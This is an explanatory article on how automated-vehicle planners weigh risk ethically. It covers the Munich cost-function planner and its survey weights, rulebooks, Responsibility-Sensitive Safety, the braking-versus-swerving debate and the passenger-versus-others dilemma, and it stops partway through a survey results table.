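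Equal weights do not remove the problem in milder cases, however. Suppose a second wide pass differs from the first only in that the cyclist's risk is 20 instead of 12. Nobody gains, but all three people now have the same risk. The average rises from 17.3 to 20, the inequality cost falls from 5.3 to zero, and their sum falls from 22.7 to 20. A planner that weights these two principles equally would therefore choose the second pass, which is more dangerous for the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down, and with this formula it can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight.

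Geisslinger's planner compares the risks from each collision separately, rather than people's total risks. It counts only collisions that involve the automated vehicle, so that vehicle's own total tends to look too high, and an equality principle based on totals would shift danger onto others to compensate. In the example, comparing collisions separately adds a fourth figure, the passenger's zero risk from hitting the cyclist. With equal weights, the wide pass still has the better score, 24.3 to 33.5. The incentive to level down remains, but it now applies to whichever single risk is lowest.

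### The least worst harm

*M* = (max *H*ᵢ)ᵞ

The maximin principle considers only the harm of the worst possible collision, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger and colleagues include it because a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same risk figure. They take the priority given to the worst-off from Rawls. The principle ranks the two passes equally, since a collision with the cyclist has a harm of 0.6 in both, and favours waiting, where the worst harm is 0.3.

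Ignoring probability can lead to terrible choices. In an example from the 2021 paper, one option gives a single person a 1 percent chance of a harm of 1 and leaves everyone else safe. The other option would certainly inflict a harm of 0.99 on that person and on any number of others. Maximin picks the second option because its worst possible harm is 0.99, compared with 1 for the first.

Another difficulty is that harm values such as 0.6 are thousands of times larger than the risks in the other terms. The exponent *γ*, which is at least 1 and which Geisslinger set by experiment, shrinks them to a similar size. But it exaggerates the relative differences between harm values. If *γ* is 15, a harm of 0.6 adds 47 per 100,000 to the cost and a harm of 0.7 adds 475. A small change in impact speed could then outweigh every other risk in the cyclist example, although the harm model is too crude to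 support distinctions that fine.

### A discount for responsibility

*D* = *r*₁*R*₁ + *r*₂*R*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ

Each *r* measures how responsible a person is for the danger, from 0 (not at all) up to but not including 1. Subtracting *D* makes that person's risk count for less in the average. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair to people who behave properly. It may also discourage pedestrians who know that automated vehicles will stop from stepping in front of them.

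Responsibility can arise in several ways. The planner calculates each road user's reachable set, the area they can reach without breaking the laws of physics or the rules of the road. If a possible collision lies outside the cyclist's reachable set, she is responsible for avoiding it because she would have to break a rule to be there. A driver who runs into the vehicle ahead is responsible because they had room to avoid it. Everyone in a motor vehicle also carries a little responsibility, however well they drive, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

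This last kind protects cyclists. If *r* is just 0.1 for the passenger and the oncoming driver, the average risk after the discount is 16.0 for the wide pass and 16.4 for the close one, so the wide pass is better even without the equality principle. If instead the cyclist has broken a rule and has an *r* of 0.5, the close pass has a much lower average risk, 9.7 compared with 15.3. But the discount doesn't change the equality term, and the wide pass is still better when average risk and equality are weighted equally.

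The discount has to be smaller than the risk it reduces, or endangering people who break rules would lower the cost. Geisslinger recognised this danger, which is why *r* must stay below 1 and why his thesis divides the weight on *D* by *n*. The preprint omits this division. With three people and an *r* of 0.5, it would add a third of the cyclist's risk to the cost through the average and subtract half of her risk through the discount, so the two terms together would lower the cost as her danger increased.

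A vehicle can also misjudge who is responsible. It may detect a car swerving across a line but not the other car that forced the swerve. Geisslinger and colleagues also mention Antti Kauppinen's point that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly is different from one running for their life. They accept that the software will not always be able to distinguish the two, and they leave the values of *r* for particular offences to later research.

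### The price of delay

If only risk counted, the vehicle would wait behind the cyclist indefinitely. It passes only because waiting also has a mobility cost in lost time and comfort. Whoever sets the weight on that cost therefore decides how much risk is acceptable to save a few seconds. With equal weights on average risk and equality, the wide pass has the lower total cost once the mobility cost of waiting is at least 19.7 per 100,000 higher than that of passing. Including the maximin principle with a *γ* of 15 raises this threshold to 66.7.

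The planner's paper gives no value for this weight, and *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises it for not specifying how much progress the vehicle has to make. In the simulations for his thesis, Geisslinger penalised deviating from the target speed and straying from the reference path. He chose the weights of these two penalties by trial and error and kept them the same for every planner, so that differences in the results came from how each planner treated risk.

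### Asking people for the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues did not want engineers alone to choose the ethical weights, so they surveyed the public online in the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Each of its nine questions described two people and two options. In one question, the first option gives the first person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second safe. The second option gives the first person a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 percent chance of a harm of 1. The average risk is 0.24 in both, so respondents had to choose between the lower worst harm of the first option and the more equal split of risk in the second. They judged as outsiders who did not know which person they might be, an idea borrowed from Rawls.

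Geisslinger excluded people who answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247 respondents. Their average weights were 53.5 percent for the Bayes principle, 34.7 percent for maximin and 11.7 percent for equality. Some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6 percent of respondents, compared with about 7 percent if people had answered at random. This suggests that the principles cover much of what respondents cared about in these questions. The equality weight is low enough to avoid levelling down in the cyclist example.

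The respondents were not representative. About 80 percent were men, most were German, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. They also disagreed widely, especially about maximin. Geisslinger describes the average as a compromise, not a consensus.

It is also doubtful whether the answers apply to driving. The questions used probabilities such as 20 or 80 percent, thousands of times higher than those a planner normally handles. They used unadjusted harm values, whereas the planner reduces them with *γ*. A maximin weight of 35 percent therefore means something different in the survey than in the planner.

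### The simulation test

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. The scenarios included city streets, country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were deliberately difficult. The researchers compared three versions of the planner: an "ethical" one that gave equal weight to the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, a "selfish" one that counted only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

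Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical and selfish planners put the automated vehicle at similar risk, but the ethical one put other road users at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The two planners differed less clearly in the accidents that happened in the simulation, and the total harm to other road users was similar. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

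For his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with the weights from the survey and also tested each principle by itself. The table shows the total harm from all accidents. A total of 15 means about 15 expected serious injuries in the 2,000 scenarios.

| Planner | Automated vehicle | All other road users | Vulnerable road users among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
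| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut total harm by almost half compared with the standard one. It also protected other people, because a collision the vehicle avoids can't hurt anyone. The ethical planner lowered the total by only another 0.33.

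Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner mainly shifted harm from vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, to people in vehicles. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 1.91, while harm to the automated vehicle's occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07. People in other vehicles, who had no say in the decision, therefore bore about two thirds of the added harm.

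Maximin did worst of the three principles. It was barely safer than ignoring risk, and it caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as the Bayes principle, although its purpose is to protect the worst-off. Planning around the worst possible collision evidently does little to prevent more likely ones. Equality protected vulnerable road users best but was much less safe for the automated vehicle.

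Geisslinger also found that the principles usually led to similar trajectories, so an observer would hardly notice the difference between an ethical and a selfish planner in a typical scenario. For each pair of principles, however, the chosen positions were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds in some scenarios.

The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the automated vehicle. A car behind it might hit it at low speed without braking, which a real driver would rarely do. Since only the automated vehicle could act to avoid a crash, the researchers had to leave the responsibility principle out of the test. The scenarios were also much harder than normal traffic. In a 2023 competition that used CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved only 36 percent of the scenarios in one phase and 50 percent in the other. The results may show which planner better protects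 which road users, but they can't be used to estimate how many injuries to expect on real roads.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk made a larger difference than replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one. With a limit of one in 1,000, the ethical planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 14.13, and with one in 100,000 it fell to 12.00. Each group's share of the harm hardly changed. With a limit of one in a million, total harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects it rose because the simulated traffic did not react. On a real road, others will brake for a cautious vehicle that slows down or stops, but in the simulation they would have driven into it.

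### Criticism and later work

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that some of the principles are taken out of context and that the principles can directly conflict.

The principles conflict here, since the Bayes principle favours the close pass, while the equality principle favours the wide one. Geisslinger and colleagues use similar conflicts to argue that no single principle is enough. But adding the principles together doesn't explain why one should outweigh another, or by how much. The weights determine that, and so far only a small survey supports them.

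The criticism about context applies especially to the maximin principle. Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, not for single decisions. In their 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues themselves describe it as a rule for situations where probabilities are unavailable. Yet the planner estimates those probabilities, and the maximin term then does not use them. Maximin's poor results in the simulation suggest that this is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

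The group does not seem to have published a direct reply. In his thesis, Geisslinger defends the general approach by contrasting philosophers, who want theories to be consistent and complete, with engineers, who try to improve on what exists. He offers the planner as a first suggestion. This is a reasonable defence of combining imperfect principles, but it does not justify keeping a principle that makes the results worse.

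The planner's code is public, which has allowed other researchers to build on it. According to TUMFTM, running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) compared the original planner with their own version, which had a modified prediction network and an extra cost for total risk. Their version completed 77.95 percent of the scenarios, compared with 70.70 percent for the original, and lowered total harm from 22.35 to 18.16. But harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suggest that the extra cost may have put too much weight on the total, the weakness that the equality principle was meant to correct. Because they changed the prediction network and the cost function together, the effect of each change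 is unclear.

Their figures for the original planner also cast doubt on small differences in the Munich results. They measured a total harm of 22.35, compared with 15.21 in Geisslinger's thesis. The settings may have differed, but this gap is more than 20 times as large as the one between the ethical and selfish planners. The difference in harm to vulnerable road users is more substantial, but it is also based on few accidents.

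*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the Bayes, equality and maximin principles to reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error. Its "ethical" mode combines all three principles, while its "selfish" mode counts only the risk to the automated vehicle. The weights influence what the software learns during training instead of being used to rank candidate trajectories on the road, which makes it harder to trace a particular choice to one principle.

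The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to test the planner on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR, but the prototype was too slow. On one core of a laptop processor, it needed 2.7 milliseconds per candidate trajectory, plus about 107 milliseconds for predictions and reachable sets in a scene with five road users. Even 25 candidates would take about 175 milliseconds, more than the 100 milliseconds available in each planning cycle. Geisslinger expected a faster programming language and parallel computing to solve this. The ethical formulas accounted for only about 0.1 percent of the extra computing time, and nearly all the rest went into estimating the risks.

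## Putting rules before costs

The Munich planner adds most considerations into a single cost, so saving enough time can justify a little more danger until someone's risk reaches the permitted maximum. Other planners rule out some of these trades. Some use constraints, and others rank their rules so that a minor rule matters only once the more important ones are settled.

### Duties as constraints

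In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match two standard tools of control engineering to two families of moral theory. A cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and a constraint resembles a duty.

There is a practical reason for using both constraints and costs. A designer who wants the vehicle to avoid pedestrians, however sharply it has to steer, could assign a collision a million times the cost of a sudden turn of the wheel. But costs of such different sizes cause numerical problems and can produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They also obscure the priority of avoiding collisions over avoiding sharp turns. With a constraint against collisions, the vehicle never hits anyone as long as steering, braking or both could prevent it.

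Sometimes no trajectory meets every constraint, but the vehicle must still act. Gerdes and Thornton therefore use soft constraints, which hold whenever possible and turn into very high costs when they conflict. The sizes of those costs determine which constraint gives way. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that the vehicle should above all avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then any other object.

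These rules refer to collisions instead of injuries, so the vehicle only has to recognise what kind of object is in front of it. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the outcome will sometimes be worse overall, for example when the vehicle causes serious property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. The choice is harder when a vehicle must either brush against a cyclist at walking pace or hit an oncoming car head-on. Under their ranking, the vehicle would choose the head-on crash, which could kill people in both cars.

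Gerdes and Thornton treat most traffic laws as costs, because human drivers already weigh them against other goals. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane on a two-lane road. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the vehicle stops and stays there, adding to the blockage for traffic behind it. If they are soft constraints, the vehicle can go around the obstacle through the other lane or over the shoulder. The constraint against collisions still keeps it out of the other lane when a car is coming.

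*Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, a journal article by Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), also uses this division between duties and consequences. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), addresses uncertainty with controllers that adjust the vehicle's speed according to the estimated probability that a pedestrian will cross. She tested them in a real vehicle on a closed course.

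### Strict priority and its approximations

A model predictive controller simulates the next few seconds, finds the steering and speed that give the best result, carries out the first step and repeats. If its objectives are strictly ranked, it finds the trajectories that do best on the most important objective and uses the next one only to choose among those. Mathematicians call this lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. In 2020, Hong Wang and colleagues proposed a lexicographic model predictive controller for ethical decisions in automated vehicles.

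Strict priority takes a lot of computing time because the controller has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each level in every planning cycle. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) approximates strict priority by solving a single problem. The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulation, comfort and efficiency) and gives each tier a much larger weight than the tier below. The median solving time was 28 milliseconds and the longest was 104, which is roughly fast enough for ten plans a second.

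Hajieghrary and colleagues stress that this gives the higher tiers an advantage but not strict priority. The planner penalises the square of each violation, so small violations add almost nothing to the total penalty. Suppose safety has a weight of 10,000 and efficiency a weight of 1. A safety violation of 0.01 then adds a penalty of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, the same as an efficiency violation of 1, and the planner would accept it if doing so reduced the efficiency penalty by more than 1. Even collision avoidance is a soft constraint. Hajieghrary and colleagues kept the squares because squaring made the solver more reliable.

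The researchers tested the planner in simulation on 150 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and compared it with a replay of what the human driver had done. The planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points lower than the human's. But it scored 2.3 points lower on obeying speed limits and 2.1 points lower on staying on the drivable surface, mainly in scenarios where its path differed most from the human's. The tiers are also debatable, since keeping a safe following distance is in the lowest one, below passenger comfort. The lead researchers work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and describe the planner as research rather than part of any product.

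### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule-ranking method developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds the car spends above the limit, and a rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. A vehicle that has to break a rule can therefore break it as little as possible.

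A rulebook ranks these rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. For example, a vehicle that can't stop before an obstacle may cross a double solid line, because avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane. Censi and colleagues don't rule out any outcome as infeasible, so the vehicle can still choose when every option is terrible.

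The ranking can be incomplete. A rulebook might put both lane-keeping and clearance from obstacles below safety without ranking them against each other. Developers can later add rankings, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference the original rulebook had settled. A government could therefore set the most important priorities after a public debate and let manufacturers fill in the rest. By contrast, a method by Xiao and colleagues, described in the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), puts every rule into a ranked class from the start, so any two rules can be compared.

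In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a vehicle can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming car. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the vehicle's fault above avoiding those that would be someone else's, so the vehicle stays in its lane. This seems reasonable here, but a strict ranking applies however unequal the crashes are. If a child runs into the road and the vehicle could save the child by gently scraping an occupied car, under the same rulebook it would hit the child. Ranking serious injuries above fault would solve this case. But any strict ranking lets a tiny violation of a higher rule outweigh an enormous violation of a lower one.

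The right ranking may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing automated driving, uses rulebooks whose priorities can change. For example, an ambulance on duty might put progress above the rules of the road and briefly drive against traffic. This is more realistic than a fixed ranking, but somebody has to justify a ranking for every kind of situation.

### Rules with a tolerance

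Strict ranking works badly with probabilities. In the cyclist example, the risk to the cyclist is 3 per 100,000 if the car waits, 12 if it passes wide and 42 if it passes close. If protecting her ranks above making progress, the car will never overtake, because waiting is less risky for her than passing. Two trajectories almost never have exactly the same risk, so lower-ranked rules almost never affect the choice.

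Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, solves this by giving each rule a risk measure *q* and a threshold *γ*. The planner compares only the excess risk:

*e* = max(*q* − *γ*, 0)

Trajectories at or below a rule's threshold tie, and the planner uses the next rule to choose between them. Suppose the threshold is 15 for the cyclist and 25 for each person in a car. The close pass exceeds the cyclist's threshold by 27, while waiting and passing wide exceed no threshold. The car therefore passes wide, which makes more progress than waiting. If the cyclist's threshold were 10, the car would wait. If every trajectory exceeded the threshold of the highest-ranked rule, the planner would first minimize that excess.

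The thresholds resemble the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, but here the car ignores any risk below the threshold. It treats a pass that gives the cyclist a risk of 14 as equal to one that gives her a risk of 4, so it would choose the more dangerous pass to save a fraction of a second. An extra rule for reducing the remaining risk would not easily fix this. If the rule ranked above progress, the car would again never overtake. If it ranked below, it would almost never affect the car's choice, unless progress had a tolerance too. A cost function handles these small differences better.

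*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) proves that such rulebooks rank trajectories consistently and suggests using them to choose among a few candidates from different planners. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm instead searches a continuous range of trajectories and calculates how far its answer could be from the best one. Wongpiromsarn tested it on a simulated motorway merge, where avoiding collisions ranked first, followed by not forcing the car behind to brake, keeping three-second gaps, and comfort.

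### Ranking people

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes an "ethical valence theory" in which every road user has a claim not to be harmed. The claim is stronger if their injury would be worse. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how strongly the public would want the vehicle to protect them. In the paper's example, pedestrians under 18 rank first and adult passengers last. The theory applies only in dilemmas, when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule.

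A "moral profile" then determines how the vehicle weighs its passengers' safety against everyone else's. Under "risk-averse altruism", it protects the person with the highest valence unless the risk to its passengers is severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. A risk is severe if the collision would change the person's velocity by more than a fixed amount, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 for someone in a frontal vehicle crash.

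Evans and colleagues simulated a vehicle that has to hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The two profiles made opposite choices, and both choices changed with the vehicle's speed:

| Vehicle's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, every collision is severe. The altruistic profile therefore switches to protecting the passengers, and the egoistic profile switches to protecting the pedestrian. Someone who chose an altruistic vehicle might be surprised that it would run over a young pedestrian at 54 km/h but not at 27 km/h.

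Near a threshold, a small error in the estimated speed could change who gets hit. A cost function also switches between options, but only where it rates them as equally bad, so an error there matters less. The simulation assumed that the vehicle knew everyone's position perfectly. The only uncertainty was whether the vehicle would carry out its manoeuvre as planned, and in most cases Evans and colleagues set the chance that it would at 80 percent.

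Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their theory discriminates between road users and that ranking people by age would conflict with German ethics guidelines. They suggest that broad categories such as pedestrian and cyclist might be acceptable. The theory remains a research proposal. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), a later version by Evans, de Moura and colleagues, combines the theory with a fixed set of parameters that describe the risk of each possible accident.

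### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) specifies how a vehicle must drive so that it never causes a crash, rather than ranking victims. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They based it on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

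Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses five driving rules mathematically. A vehicle must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or take the right of way when others don't give it. It must be careful where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Software can check these requirements however the planner chooses a trajectory.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum safe distance is

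*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car, *v* the speed of the car in front and *ρ* the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate *B*. The rear car accelerates at rate *a* until it responds, and then brakes at rate *b*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The safe distance is then

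10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 metres

which is a gap of about two seconds. If the gap becomes shorter, the rear car may accelerate by no more than 2 during its response time, and must then brake by at least 4 until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the absence of collisions along the direction of travel with KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and carried the guarantee over to working code.

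RSS doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. There would be no crashes if every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, but human drivers often break the rules. RSS also doesn't settle true dilemmas, such as whether causing a minor crash would be justified to prevent a fatal one, because it requires a vehicle to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another.

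The guarantee also depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance would be 45.4 metres. If it could stop instantly, as it nearly does when it hits something solid, the distance would be 65.4 metres. Assuming the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 reduces the distance to 22 metres. A manufacturer could therefore let its cars follow others much more closely by choosing optimistic values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values.

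These values partly reflect what a society accepts. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and the line between the two can differ from place to place. Researchers have since extended RSS to swerving and to errors in perception, according to the references in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022).

### Why a ban needs a threshold

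A vehicle that had to avoid all risk would never move off, so a usable ban on harming people needs a threshold below which the chance of harm is acceptable. Risk-aware rulebooks make this threshold explicit. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), it is implicit in the assumptions. For example, assuming that the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s² means accepting the chance that it will brake harder.

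Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that such thresholds lead to contradictions. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop the skier is to shoot. The skier may be a murderer or may know nothing about the danger. Suppose killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, but shooting is permissible if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 percent. Now suppose two skiers each threaten a different group of ten, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 percent, so shooting both skiers is forbidden.

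The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose a planner forbids any manoeuvre with more than a 15 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring a cyclist. It allows the car to pass one cyclist at a risk of 12 in 100,000. If two cyclists ride together, it forbids passing both in one manoeuvre, because the risk is about 24 in 100,000. If they ride a minute apart, the car may pass each of them, although the total risk is the same.

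Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that the threshold should apply to each potential victim rather than to the combined act. On this view, each skier's claim not to be killed concerns only that skier, so both shots are permissible. The car may likewise pass both cyclists, however they are riding. This fits the idea that we owe duties to individual people. The Munich planner's limit and the thresholds in the cyclist example above also apply to each person separately.

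But permitted risks still add up when the same person faces them repeatedly. If cars pass a commuting cyclist 1,000 times, each time at a risk of 12 per 100,000, she has an 11 percent chance of serious injury, even though each pass is permitted. The limit could instead cover her total risk over a year, but no vehicle would have a record of the risk others had already imposed on her. Designers would also have to decide how to divide that total between manoeuvres, which would bring back the trades that the ban was supposed to prevent.

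This is a strong objection to treating thresholds as absolute moral boundaries, but not to using them as engineering limits. A cost function avoids the inconsistency because two risks of 12 add up to 24, but it would let many small time savings outweigh a serious danger to one person. A planner that combines a cost for every risk with a limit on the largest ones can reduce both problems, although the limit will always be somewhat arbitrary.

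### Braking as the default

The philosopher Jan Hölzer defends the much simpler rule that a vehicle should brake instead of swerving when a crash is imminent. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) responds to a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who think a vehicle may swerve to save a larger group. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the article as a doctoral student.

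Hölzer's main argument is about uncertainty. Braking makes most crashes less severe even if the vehicle has misjudged the situation. Swerving creates new dangers, because people in the next lane may react unpredictably and the sensors may have missed someone. Leaving the road is worse still, since the vehicle may lose its grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. The software would have to estimate all these risks reliably to justify swerving, and Hölzer doubts it can yet.

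He also appeals to fairness. Most real dilemmas would probably arise because someone broke a traffic rule, and it seems wrong to endanger people who obeyed the rules to save those who didn't. Paulo and Kirchmair cite a study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray as evidence that 81.6 percent of people would save the larger group even if they could choose to treat everyone equally. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6 percent choosing equal treatment and 17.9 percent choosing to save more lives. If so, public support for swerving is much weaker than the book suggests.

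UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets a similar but less absolute rule. According to Hölzer, it allows a vehicle to swerve if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision in the vehicle's predicted path and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

Always braking would lead to avoidable deaths in some situations, particularly at higher speeds. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead when a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second starts to brake or swerve. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need 25 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at 32 km/h. With a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it could move two metres to the side within 18 metres and miss the pedestrian. Doubling the speed doubles the distance needed to swerve but quadruples the distance needed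 to brake. With these figures, braking needs less distance at typical town speeds, and swerving needs less above roughly 50 km/h. This calculation is simplified, and a pedestrian who moves might step into the vehicle's new path.

Braking may also fail when the danger is moving towards the vehicle. In Nyholm and Smids's truck case, stopping would leave the five passengers in the truck's way. If braking was certain to kill all five and swerving had a 10 percent chance of killing the pedestrian on the pavement, braking would lead to 4.9 more deaths on average than swerving. On a motorway, an emergency stop can also cause a crash with a truck following close behind.

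Most of these cases support allowing exceptions to the default, as the UN regulation does. The difficult question is how low the estimated risk of swerving must be before the vehicle does so. Suppose that a vehicle will certainly hit a pedestrian if it brakes, causing a harm of 0.3. Swerving is harmless unless there is an unseen car in the next lane, in which case three people each suffer a harm of 0.8. Swerving then has the lower expected harm if the chance of an unseen car is below 12.5 percent. A rule that allowed swerving only below 1 percent would cause more harm on average when the true chance was between 1 and 12.5 percent. But if the software often estimated 1 percent when the true chance was 20 percent, the stricter rule would be safer.

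## Dividing risk between passengers and other people

Whether a planner relies on a cost function, constraints or a braking default, somebody has to decide how much weight to give its passengers' safety relative to everyone else's. Giving passengers priority benefits people who buy automated vehicles, but it may put pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles at greater risk, usually without their having any say in the decision.

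*Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* (2026), proposals from the Japanese traffic safety association IATSS, illustrates the conflict with two imaginary manufacturers. Company A's vehicles kill 10 of their own occupants and 84 other people. Company B's kill 1 occupant and 93 other people. The total is 94 in both cases, but many buyers would prefer Company B because its vehicles kill fewer occupants. They would have the same reason to prefer it if its vehicles killed 99 other people, for a total of 100.

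IATSS recommends protecting people outside the vehicle at least as much as its occupants, because a heavy vehicle moving at high speed creates the danger. It also gives a counterargument that people outside benefit too if automated vehicles make society safer and richer, so there is no reason to distinguish between inside and outside. That counterargument supports equal protection, under which the two companies tie, so neither argument favours Company B.

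The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Goodall recommends to designers, distinguishes the people exposed to a risk from those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. He asks, among other things, whether the people exposed also benefit, and whether the decision-maker gains from exposing others. A passenger is exposed to the risk but benefits from the journey, while a pedestrian on the same street is also exposed and may not benefit.

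### The social dilemma

The best-known evidence on what buyers want comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), whose *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* appeared in *Science* in 2016. They ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015, paying each participant 25 cents. Most questions were about a vehicle that could save a group of pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. The rating scales in the table start at 0 or 1 and end at 100.

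| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76 percent said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the vehicle sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23 percent approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each vehicle, if a family member is riding with you? | Median of 50 for one that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
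| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a vehicle that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's vehicles, 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a vehicle with and without such a law? | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without |

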